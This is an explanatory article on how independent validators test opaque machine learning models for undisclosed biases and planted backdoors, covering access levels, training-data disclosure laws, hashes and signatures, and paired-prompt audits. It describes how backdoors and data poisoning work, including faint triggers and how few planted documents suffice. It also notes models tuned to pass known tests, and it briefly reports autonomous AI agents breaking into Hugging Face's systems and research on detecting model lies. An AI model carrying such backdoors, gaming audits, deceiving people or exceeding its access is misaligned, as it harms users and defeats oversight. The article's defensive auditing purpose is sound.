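# Hidden biases and backdoors in opaque machine learning models, and how independent validators look for them

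## What a developer can see in a model and an outside validator cannot

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Employers use such models to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Most of these users did not build their models, which may have faults that ordinary testing misses. A model may treat some people or subjects worse than others for reasons unrelated to the task, or someone may have planted a rule in it that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. A validator is a person or organization, independent of the developer, that tests a model for such faults and reports on it.

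The developer can examine the examples the model learned from, the code that trained it and the results of internal tests. A validator often has only the finished model, or only an interface for sending it questions and receiving its answers. This lack of usable information about a model's training data, training procedure or internals is called opacity.

### From training data to weights

Most current models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple processing nodes called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a numerical strength, called its weight. The weights and the code that runs them determine the model's behaviour. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output.

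The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce a model's weights. They first collect and clean training data, which for a leading model includes an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the same weights, using smaller and more carefully chosen sets of examples or rewards for good answers, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools or refuses certain requests. Finally, the developer combines the model with other parts, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks harmful text, to make a product.

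Faults can enter at any of these stages. The data may underrepresent a group, the people who rated answers in post-training may have shared a prejudice, or an attacker may have added or altered training examples (data poisoning). The effects all end up in one set of numbers, the model's weights, with no record of which example changed which weight.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so in one sense nothing in it is hidden. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) grants that code and weights together completely and faithfully explain what a model does. But they are useless to a human reader. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per weight, and a person reading day and night for a year would get through far less than half of that.

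Length makes a network hard to understand, but a bigger obstacle is that its obvious parts (neurons, whole layers) do not always match single, intelligible computations, unlike the parts of a long program written by people, which have names and purposes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that researchers have learned a good deal about activations but little about how the weights compute with them. Their method splits the weights into simpler pieces, and they demonstrated it on a language model with 67 million weights, about a hundredth the size of the small model above.

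Some researchers have recently asked another AI to read a model's weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small language models as plain text, with no way to run code. In all 10 runs, Astra picked out a model trained on poisoned data, and in 7 of 10 it picked out one poisoned later by an extra round of training. It never identified the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar mix of success and failure when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude did the local arithmetic correctly but relied on famous datasets to interpret it, and mistook a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animal photographs.

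Watching a model run can help a validator find a hidden bias. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises an MIT experiment in which Astra failed in all four attempts to spot a flattering language model from weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs of models once it had a tool for viewing attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. But running a model requires an input, and the difficulty with a backdoor is choosing one that triggers it.

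### Biases and backdoors

An undisclosed bias is a systematic difference in a model's treatment of groups, topics or contexts that is irrelevant to the task and that the developer has not reported. For a model that says yes or no, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give one common yardstick, statistical parity:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid G_1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid G_2]\,\right|\le \eta$$

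Here f(x) is 1 if the model selects person x and 0 otherwise, the two averages are taken over groups G₁ and G₂, and η is the largest gap the validator will tolerate. Suppose a hiring model shortlists 30% of male applicants and 22% of female applicants. The gap is 8 percentage points, so the model fails if η is 5 points. The gap alone does not prove bias in the sense defined above, because the two pools of applicants might differ in relevant experience. That explanation is ruled out if the model also scores an application lower when only the applicant's sex changes.

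A backdoor is a planted rule that makes a model behave normally except when a particular condition appears in its input. The condition is the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is the payload. If f₀ is the clean model that the user believes they have, a backdoored model f gives nearly the same answers as f₀ on every input without the trigger. The two models will therefore score about the same on a test set without the trigger.

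In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) built backdoors in networks of only about 2,000 weights, which sort short sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) into classes. In the standard version, a particular token in first position sends the sequence to a class the attacker chose. In a fainter version, the trigger usually works in only 40 to 90% of cases, which the attacker accepts because the backdoor leaves much less of a mark on the weights. They also explain that activations are a poor place to start a search, because methods that interpret them describe what a model computes on a given input, so the validator must already have the trigger.

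A bias shows up only when a validator compares inputs that differ in the relevant respect, and a backdoor shows up only when the input contains its trigger. A bias usually shifts a model's average output across a broad class of inputs, while a backdoor's trigger can be a single phrase out of all possible phrases. Backdoors are planted deliberately, but a bias can be unintentional. Whoever planted a backdoor knows about it, but the developer may not if an outsider did it by poisoning the training data. The developer may know about a bias and not disclose it, or nobody may know about it.

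These distinctions can blur in practice, as they do with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that 19% of the model's answers to plain coding requests contained vulnerable code. When the instructions added the irrelevant detail that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike tried 121 configurations with such irrelevant details on 50 coding tasks, five times each, and used another language model to score the results. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, that language model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

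Each configuration produced 250 answers, so the rise amounts to about 20 extra bad answers, and one or two of the 121 configurations could show a rise that large by chance. The significant deviations for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) are stronger evidence, because Chinese authorities are sensitive about all three subjects.

This is a bias by the definitions above, because the model does worse work in a context irrelevant to the task. A weak backdoor would look roughly the same, with a place name as the trigger and insecure code as the payload. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to comply with Chinese content rules may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work, but says it lacks the information to settle the cause. More queries would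 make the 27.2% estimate more precise but would not reveal anyone's intent. CrowdStrike had the open weights and tested the full model directly, but still could not determine the cause. The training data and the instructions behind the post-training might have revealed it.

Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem. Some file formats can hold program code alongside the weights, and the computer runs that code when it loads the file. Security scanners can look for such code, and formats that store only numbers exclude it. Neither measure protects against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

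### Four kinds of access

A validator's options depend on the access the developer provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. Black-box access lets the validator send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to weights, activations and gradients (which measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly), and lets the validator fine-tune the model, or train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the model was made, such as data, code, documentation and internal test results.

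| Test | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and hand-written attacks | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | no | yes, if shared | yes | no |
| Attacks that use gradients or alter activations | no | no | yes | no |
| Study of the model's internal mechanisms | no | no | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning to bring out dormant behaviour | no | no | yes | no |
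| Review of training data, methods and source code | no | no | no | yes |

The last column covers only information, so a validator needs it together with one of the other columns. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which the validator can run any white-box test through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They propose this arrangement, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality agreements to address developers' fear of leaks.

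Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for an audit, first because there are too many possible inputs for any set of queries to cover. A query can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but good answers to the inputs tested are weak evidence about the rest, and the failures that querying can miss include backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can also tune the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. White-box access allows other kinds of evidence. Suppose a validator wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. However many test conversations are even-handed, the model might still pander in the next one. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is much better evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

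Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so a validator can establish how a particular model behaves by querying it, but not from documents about how it was made. Black-box tests also expose no trade secrets, work unchanged when the developer switches to a new design, and let a validator test the model before release on situations that have not yet come up. Cen and Alur concede that such tests do not reveal the developer's intentions or, by themselves, indicate a remedy.

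The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, because a minimum level of access can be necessary and still insufficient. The disagreement is over what happens if regulators settle for that minimum. Casper and colleagues expect weak audits to become the norm and to create unwarranted trust in the models. Cen and Alur argue that access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary, since an audit that has to work at scale cannot be tailored to every system.

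Newer measurements suggest that how much access to a model's internals helps depends on the fault. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power on three tasks. When the task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results, access to internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power to use them. That makes sense, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

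Their second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the answers stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power they had. On average, scores rose as auditors saw more of the model's internals. This weakens one of Cen and Alur's own arguments, that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the answers come from the model and input in question, and an auditor who sees only the answers cannot check that.

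The third task was to detect lies by large language models. Detectors given 100 transcripts with one layer of activations scored 0.92, slightly better than those given 3,000 transcripts without activations (0.90). Detectors with full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from, but 0.67 on other kinds. None of the three tasks involved a backdoor, and the first two used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the figures do not carry over directly. Still, a bias that shifts averages resembles the first task, so a validator with many queries and no access to internals has a decent chance of finding it, whereas averages do not help in finding a rule triggered by one phrase.

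In practice, few validators can choose their level of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Even a serious incident may not give outsiders much more access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues recount that the investigators had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

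### Finding, tracing and repairing a fault

A validator without outside-the-box information has little idea where to look. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people. Knowing this would suggest particular social biases to test for. A list of the developer's own tests would show which areas the developer had not examined. Without such leads the validator has to guess, though CrowdStrike describes its own guess, about political subjects, as fairly easy. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies growing more secretive about data and design as competition increases, which leaves more validators without these leads.

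Opacity makes it harder to trace a known fault to its cause. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. As Cen and Alur recount, the company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider could have noticed the angry posts by using the site, but could not have seen the fivefold weighting, which was in the training procedure. For faults that come from data, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to methods that attribute a model's behaviour to specific training examples, which require access to those examples.

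A developer's simplest way to repair a model is to train it further on the cases that went wrong, but Casper and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying problem in place. They cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of large language models. To judge a repair properly, a validator would want the weights from before and after it, and the data used for it. CrowdStrike published its full list of contextual and geopolitical modifiers. If a later DeepSeek model wrote equally secure code for all of them, a validator with only the new model could not tell whether DeepSeek had removed the cause or trained on the list. If the repair is to a backdoor whose trigger no outsider has found, the validator has even less evidence, because the model passed the validator's tests before the repair as well.

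## Checking what has been disclosed about a model's data and origin

Before testing a model, a validator should gather what the developer has published about it and ask for the rest. The validator can use these documents to decide what to test, though they cannot establish how the model behaves. They may also explain results that testing alone cannot, such as why DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet.

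### Documents to request

Validators usually start with the model card, a short document in which the developer describes a model's intended uses, training, test results and known limits. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of models on Hugging Face in which only 44.2% had a card. Even a good card is a summary, so validators should also request the records it is based on.

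| Document | What it could reveal about bias | What it could reveal about a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Groups, languages or uses the developer did not test | Little beyond who trained the model and when |
| Data sources and dataset documentation | Groups or regions that are missing or over-represented | Sources that outsiders could have edited |
| Filtering rules | Filters that removed text by or about particular groups | Whether anyone screened for planted documents |
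| Post-training data | Who wrote or rated the answers, and on what instructions | Small datasets that one person could have altered |
| Parent and teacher models | Known biases the model may have inherited | Known or suspected tampering further up the chain |
| Change log | Which update introduced a difference | When the weights changed, and on whose authority |
| Internal test results | Gaps the developer found, and subjects it never examined | Which kinds of trigger the developer searched for |

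A new model can inherit faults from a parent model, which the developer took as a starting point and trained further, or from a teacher model, whose answers served as training examples. The validator therefore needs documentation for these models too. If the parent's weights are public, the validator can also test the parent to find out whether it already had a bias found in the new model.

Post-training data is worth reading closely because there is much less of it than pretraining data and it directly shapes the model's answers. Validators may also find that an unrepresentative group rated the answers, as in Casper and colleagues' example.

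Because the developer supplies all these records, they are most useful for finding faults the developer does not know about, such as an unbalanced source or a poisoned website. A developer who planted a backdoor would presumably leave it out of the records, though an unexplained training stage or a dataset missing from them might still reveal it.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much of this information companies make public about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models on which other products run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies by counting how many of 100 specific pieces of information, called indicators, each company disclosed. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution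 and use.

The companies' average score on the transparency index was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the most opaque topics. On average, companies met 31% of the indicators on how they acquired their data and 15% of those on its properties, which cover its size, languages and subject areas, and whether outsiders can access or replicate it. Eight companies met none of the indicators on properties, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size.

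| Information | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Change log | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Parent models | 7 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published on release | 4 |
| Main sources of licensed data | 1 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test sets | 0 |

If a public set of bias questions was in the training data, a model may have learned the expected answers without treating people any more evenly elsewhere. The zero in the last row means that no company published what a validator would need to rule this out. IBM is the single company in the two rows above it. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was also alone in describing its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and in giving outsiders such as auditors access to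 it.

For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion, so the scoring looks fairly consistent. The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the process. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write their own reports, down from 74% the year before. For six others, the team searched public documents itself, with help from an AI agent. All 13 companies could then respond to their draft scores, and this stage added 9.71 points on average. A low score may therefore mean that a company withheld information, or published it somewhere obscure without pointing it out.

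Mistral and Anthropic both wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only 5, so a company that doesn't take part can still avoid a large drop if it publishes enough elsewhere.

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in openness. In the 2025 edition, 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only 9 were unchanged, and several of the revised ones were stricter. The team also added four companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and those four averaged about 21. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

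A validator will learn more from the individual indicators than from the total score. Anthropic and OpenAI finished in the middle group, yet each satisfied at most 3 of the 34 indicators on how it built its model. Some indicators are also lenient. Companies have to name only the five largest sources of each kind of data, and they can usually earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids them to disclose the information. The latest edition, from December 2025, covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

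### Open weights without open data

Developers who release their weights tend to disclose more. The five open-weight developers in the index outscored the eight others on average, but much of that lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. For DeepSeek-R1, the model CrowdStrike tested, DeepSeek satisfied 2 of the 12 indicators on acquiring data and 1 of the 5 on the data's properties.

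In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the common definition of open-source software. That standard asks for a data recipe, a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. None of the sixteen releases included one.

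Some developers publish their models' weights, data and training code. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that did this for a national model it trained on public supercomputers. A validator who finds a bias in such a model can search the training data for its cause.

### Legal duties to disclose training data

The European Union's AI Act obliges anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Open-weight models are not exempt. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market by then, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until 2 August 2027. The form that providers must fill in is part of the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and asks for:

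- the amount of each type of content, in one of three bands, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion
- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets of that type in the training data
- for material the provider scraped from the web, the dates of collection and a list of the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content (less for small companies)
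- for data licensed from rightsholders, only whether such licences exist and which types of content they cover
- whether the provider trained the model on its users' data
- the parent model, and any AI models on the market that generated training examples
- measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of data sources. When a company modifies someone else's model, its summary only has to name the original model and cover the data the company added.

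Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, SpeakLeash's Bielik and Bria AI's Bria 3.2. They also found a similar but unlabelled file for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so a validator tracing its origins would find no summary for the base model.

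Blankvoort and colleagues also graded the five documents with a checklist of 242 items. Apertus came first, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights. Phi-4 came last, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft, which developed Phi-4, had answered a question about scraped public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria, for example, got full marks for its section on private data, but it used only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about that.

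Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The commissioner responsible told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

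Enforcement should produce more summaries but may do less to make them accurate. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular content was in the training data. If a provider left out an embarrassing source, an insider would be the most likely person to reveal it, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

California's AB 2013 law requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training datasets. A reader may learn from a summary where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Developers must also say whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, which could give a validator a clue about how it was filtered.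 xAI has sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and on 18 November 2026 xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

Neither law requires a summary for a model that only scores job applications, because such a model is neither general-purpose nor generative. A validator has to get information about the model's data from the developer or from the employer who bought it.

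### What a list of main sources would expose

One of the Commission's stated aims is to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is and guard against discrimination. In its summary for Bielik, SpeakLeash disclosed that the model's data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative material and included the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia. A validator who reads this might, for example, test whether the model applies Polish legal assumptions to people in other countries. If a summary lists no sources in a language that the model's users speak, the validator should test that language first.

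A skewed sample can still go unnoticed, because the summaries give almost no proportions. The middle band for text covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the provider reports one band for all its sources together. Two models could have identical summaries even if one took 5% of its text from a country's news sites and the other took 50%. Providers need to describe demographic characteristics of the overall data only where that information is readily available and relevant. They describe how they filter illegal content but not other choices about which data to keep, so a quality filter that discarded one dialect more often than another would not appear.

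Even exact proportions would not reveal some biases. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its clients' past decisions about equal numbers of male and female applicants. If those clients shortlisted women less often than equally qualified men, the model can learn the same preference even though the sample is balanced. To anticipate this, a validator needs to know who made the decisions and what criteria they used. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) similarly criticizes current laws for not revealing the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset.

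A summary of training data would almost certainly not reveal a few planted documents. Researchers have implanted backdoors with a few hundred documents, or roughly 300,000 tokens if each document has about 1,000. A provider that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens from public datasets could leave a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed, a million times the size of the planted text. If an attacker put the documents on a small website, the list of domains would probably omit it, because the list covers only the top 10%. A large website would appear among many others, with nothing to mark it as suspicious. The Commission's reasons for requiring summaries include copyright, privacy, research and competition, but not tampering.

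Providers' lists of training datasets are more useful once someone has discovered an attack. If researchers find that an attacker poisoned a well-known public dataset, a validator can look up which models used it. This works only for datasets big enough for providers to name, and a provider may have downloaded its copy before the attacker poisoned the dataset.

### Hashes, signatures and lineage records

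A validator also has to check that the file under test is the one the developer released. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, commonly with the SHA-256 method, and changing even one weight produces a different string. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one the developer published, the two files can be treated as identical. The validator should include the hash in the final report so that buyers can confirm that the results apply to their copy.

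A digital signature gives evidence of who published a file. A hash alone does not, since someone who broke into a download page could replace both the model and its hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. It is good evidence that the developer did so, provided nobody has stolen the secret key and the validator got the public key from a reliable source.

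A lineage record lists the parent model, datasets and code used to build a model, ideally with a hash for each and a signature from whoever carried out each step. If someone finds a fault in a parent model, owners can use these records to find out whether their models descend from it, which they might not otherwise know.

Signing helps protect users from someone who alters a model after its release and passes it off as the original. It does not prove that the model was clean when the developer signed it. If poisoned web pages in the training data gave the model a backdoor before signing, the hash will still match and the signature will still be valid, because the backdoor is part of the signed file. If the developer planted the backdoor, the signature may later help to establish who was responsible, but it gives the user no warning.

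Lineage records have a similar limit. A dataset's hash identifies the dataset, but does not prove that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else. The most direct check would be to repeat the training, which would cost about as much as the original run. Even then, the new weights would probably differ slightly from the original ones, because calculations spread over many chips do not always round the same way.

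A model's hash can fail to match without any tampering. People often share quantised copies of open-weight models, with the weights rounded to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Quantising changes the hash. Unless the person who made the copy published the exact method, a validator cannot easily confirm that rounding was the only change, and should test the copy as a separate model.

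A validator can't hash the file of a hosted model, so they depend on the developer's version names and change log. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a change log, but several, including Amazon, Mistral and xAI, disclose no protocol for naming and retiring versions. A validator who tested one of their hosted models in May might not know in June whether it was still the same model. Repeating a fixed set of queries can reveal that a model has changed, but the weights may be different even if the answers stay the same.

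## Testing for biases the developer has not reported

After checking the file and reading whatever documents exist, a validator can test how the model treats different people and subjects. An undisclosed bias affects ordinary outputs, so black-box access is often enough to find one. The validator still has to decide which outputs to compare, and knowing how biases arise helps with that choice.

### How bias enters a model

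Some biases come from sampling, the developer's choice of which examples to collect. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Much of the Chinese text available for training has passed through state censorship, which is a likelier cause than intent, since neither company had an obvious reason to want this difference.

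Other biases come from labels, the answers marked as correct in the training examples, such as past hiring decisions. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

A proxy target can cause bias even when the data is complete and accurate. Developers often want to predict something hard to measure, such as how ill a patient will be, but instead predict something easier to measure, such as how much the patient's care will cost. The model then misjudges how ill patients are in any group whose care costs more or less than that of equally ill patients in other groups.

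Post-training can also add biases, through the people who rate answers or the rules those raters follow. These biases may affect answers on subjects well beyond those the rules cover. A review by CEIAS, a think tank, describes one study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights and another that found Communist Party slogans in its answers about culture and tourism.

None of this necessarily lowers a model's average score by much. If a model is correct for 95% of people in a group that supplies 90% of the test cases, and for 75% of people in the group that supplies the rest, its overall accuracy is 93%. Scoring each group separately would expose the problem, unless the test set has the same faulty labels as the training data.

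### Three measures that can disagree

The statistical parity test measures the difference in selection rates between two groups. The difference in error rates compares mistakes instead. Let ŷ be 1 if a model shortlists an applicant and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the applicant is in fact qualified. For qualified applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, the difference between groups G₁ and G₂ is:

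$$D_{\text{err}}=P(\hat y=0\mid y=1,G_1)-P(\hat y=0\mid y=1,G_2)$$

A validator can write the same formula for unqualified applicants whom the model wrongly accepts. The paired-prompt difference compares each of n applications with a copy of itself in which only one attribute has changed, from a to b:

$$D_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i,a)-f(x_i,b)\right]$$

These can disagree. For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in A and 30 in B are qualified. Among the qualified applicants, 5 in A and 15 in B have had a career break.

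| What the model does | Selection gap | Gap in qualified people rejected | Paired gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlists exactly the qualified applicants | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Shortlists the best 40 in each group | 0 | 20 points | Favours B |
| Shortlists qualified applicants without a career break | 30 points | 40 points | 0 |

The groups differ in how many people are qualified, so equal selection rates force the model to make mistakes about at least one of them. The career-break rule is the worst for group B, but a paired test that changes only the applicant's group misses it. To detect it, the validator would also have to vary the career break.

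The measures also require different information. A paired test requires only queries, while measuring a selection gap requires a realistic set of applicants whose groups the validator knows. Comparing error rates also requires knowing which applicants were really qualified, and perhaps only the developer or employer knows that.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to roughly 200 million people a year. A large hospital gave the researchers the tool's inputs, prediction target and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with the patients' later health records.

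The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of risk. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

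Two of the standard measures would have missed this. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed its output. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so comparing selection rates would have shown a gap in their favour.

The researchers used a calibration test instead, which asks whether people with the same score R have the same outcome Y on average, whatever their race:

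$$E[Y\mid R,\text{Black}]=E[Y\mid R,\text{White}]$$

The two sides roughly matched when Y was the next year's medical costs, but not when Y was health. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted costs well, and the bias came from the developer's choice to train it to predict them. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care.

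Knowing the target also let Obermeyer and colleagues test a remedy, which was to train new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up. Human review had a much smaller effect. Doctors made the final enrollment decisions for most patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from the scores alone.

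Outsiders with the scores and health records could have documented the disparity. But the researchers write that without the data, target and method, "we can only guess as to the actual mechanisms" behind it.

### Running a paired-prompt audit

Economists have long tested employers for bias by sending them pairs of fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. A paired-prompt audit tests a model in the same way, using pairs of prompts that differ in only one detail. The procedure is simple, but a validator can make mistakes at every step.

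The attributes a validator tests should be irrelevant to the task, and each should have several versions, since a single name can suggest age or class as well as race. Testing only race and sex will miss other biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search that uses language models to find attributes that influence a model's decisions but that the model rarely mentions when explaining them. The tests covered hiring, loans and university admissions.

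A test for bias must change only the attribute and keep the rest of the task the same, because even a harmless change of wording can alter the result. *The Language of Security* (2026) shows that removing a single grammatical part of a prompt significantly changed how likely open models were to write insecure code. A validator who adds "based in Tibet" to a prompt should therefore compare the result with those for a neutral phrase of the same form and length and for no added phrase.

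**Repeat.** Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one answer per prompt is not enough. But new tasks are worth more than repeats. With k tasks and m repeats of each, the variance of the estimated difference D is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)\approx\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma_T^2+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{m}\right)$$

where σ_T measures how much the effect varies between tasks, and σ_R how much it varies between repeats of one task. Extra repeats shrink only the second term.

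The validator can score a yes or no on whether to interview someone without using judgement, but scoring the security of a program requires it. The validator should also decide in advance how to count refusals, because dropping them may leave different tasks on the two sides of the comparison.

**Correct for multiple comparisons.** At the usual 5% threshold, a validator who tests 100 attributes with no effect should expect about five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* uses, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. It applies this to McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the decision flipped:

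$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. Suppose 1,000 applications produce 40 flips in favour of one group and 15 in favour of the other. The paired gap is 2.5 points and χ² is 11.4. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 or 8 times in 10,000. The result is statistically significant if the validator tested 50 attributes, but not if they tested 100.

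Validators should check the scorer by having people score a sample of the answers without knowing which version of the prompt produced each one. If the scorer catches a share s of bad answers and correctly passes a share c of good ones, the measured gap is (s + c − 1) times the true gap. With both at 90%, the measured gap is only four-fifths of the true gap. This formula assumes that the scorer's error rates are the same for both versions of the prompt. A scorer that becomes stricter when a particular name or place appears can create a gap where none exists.

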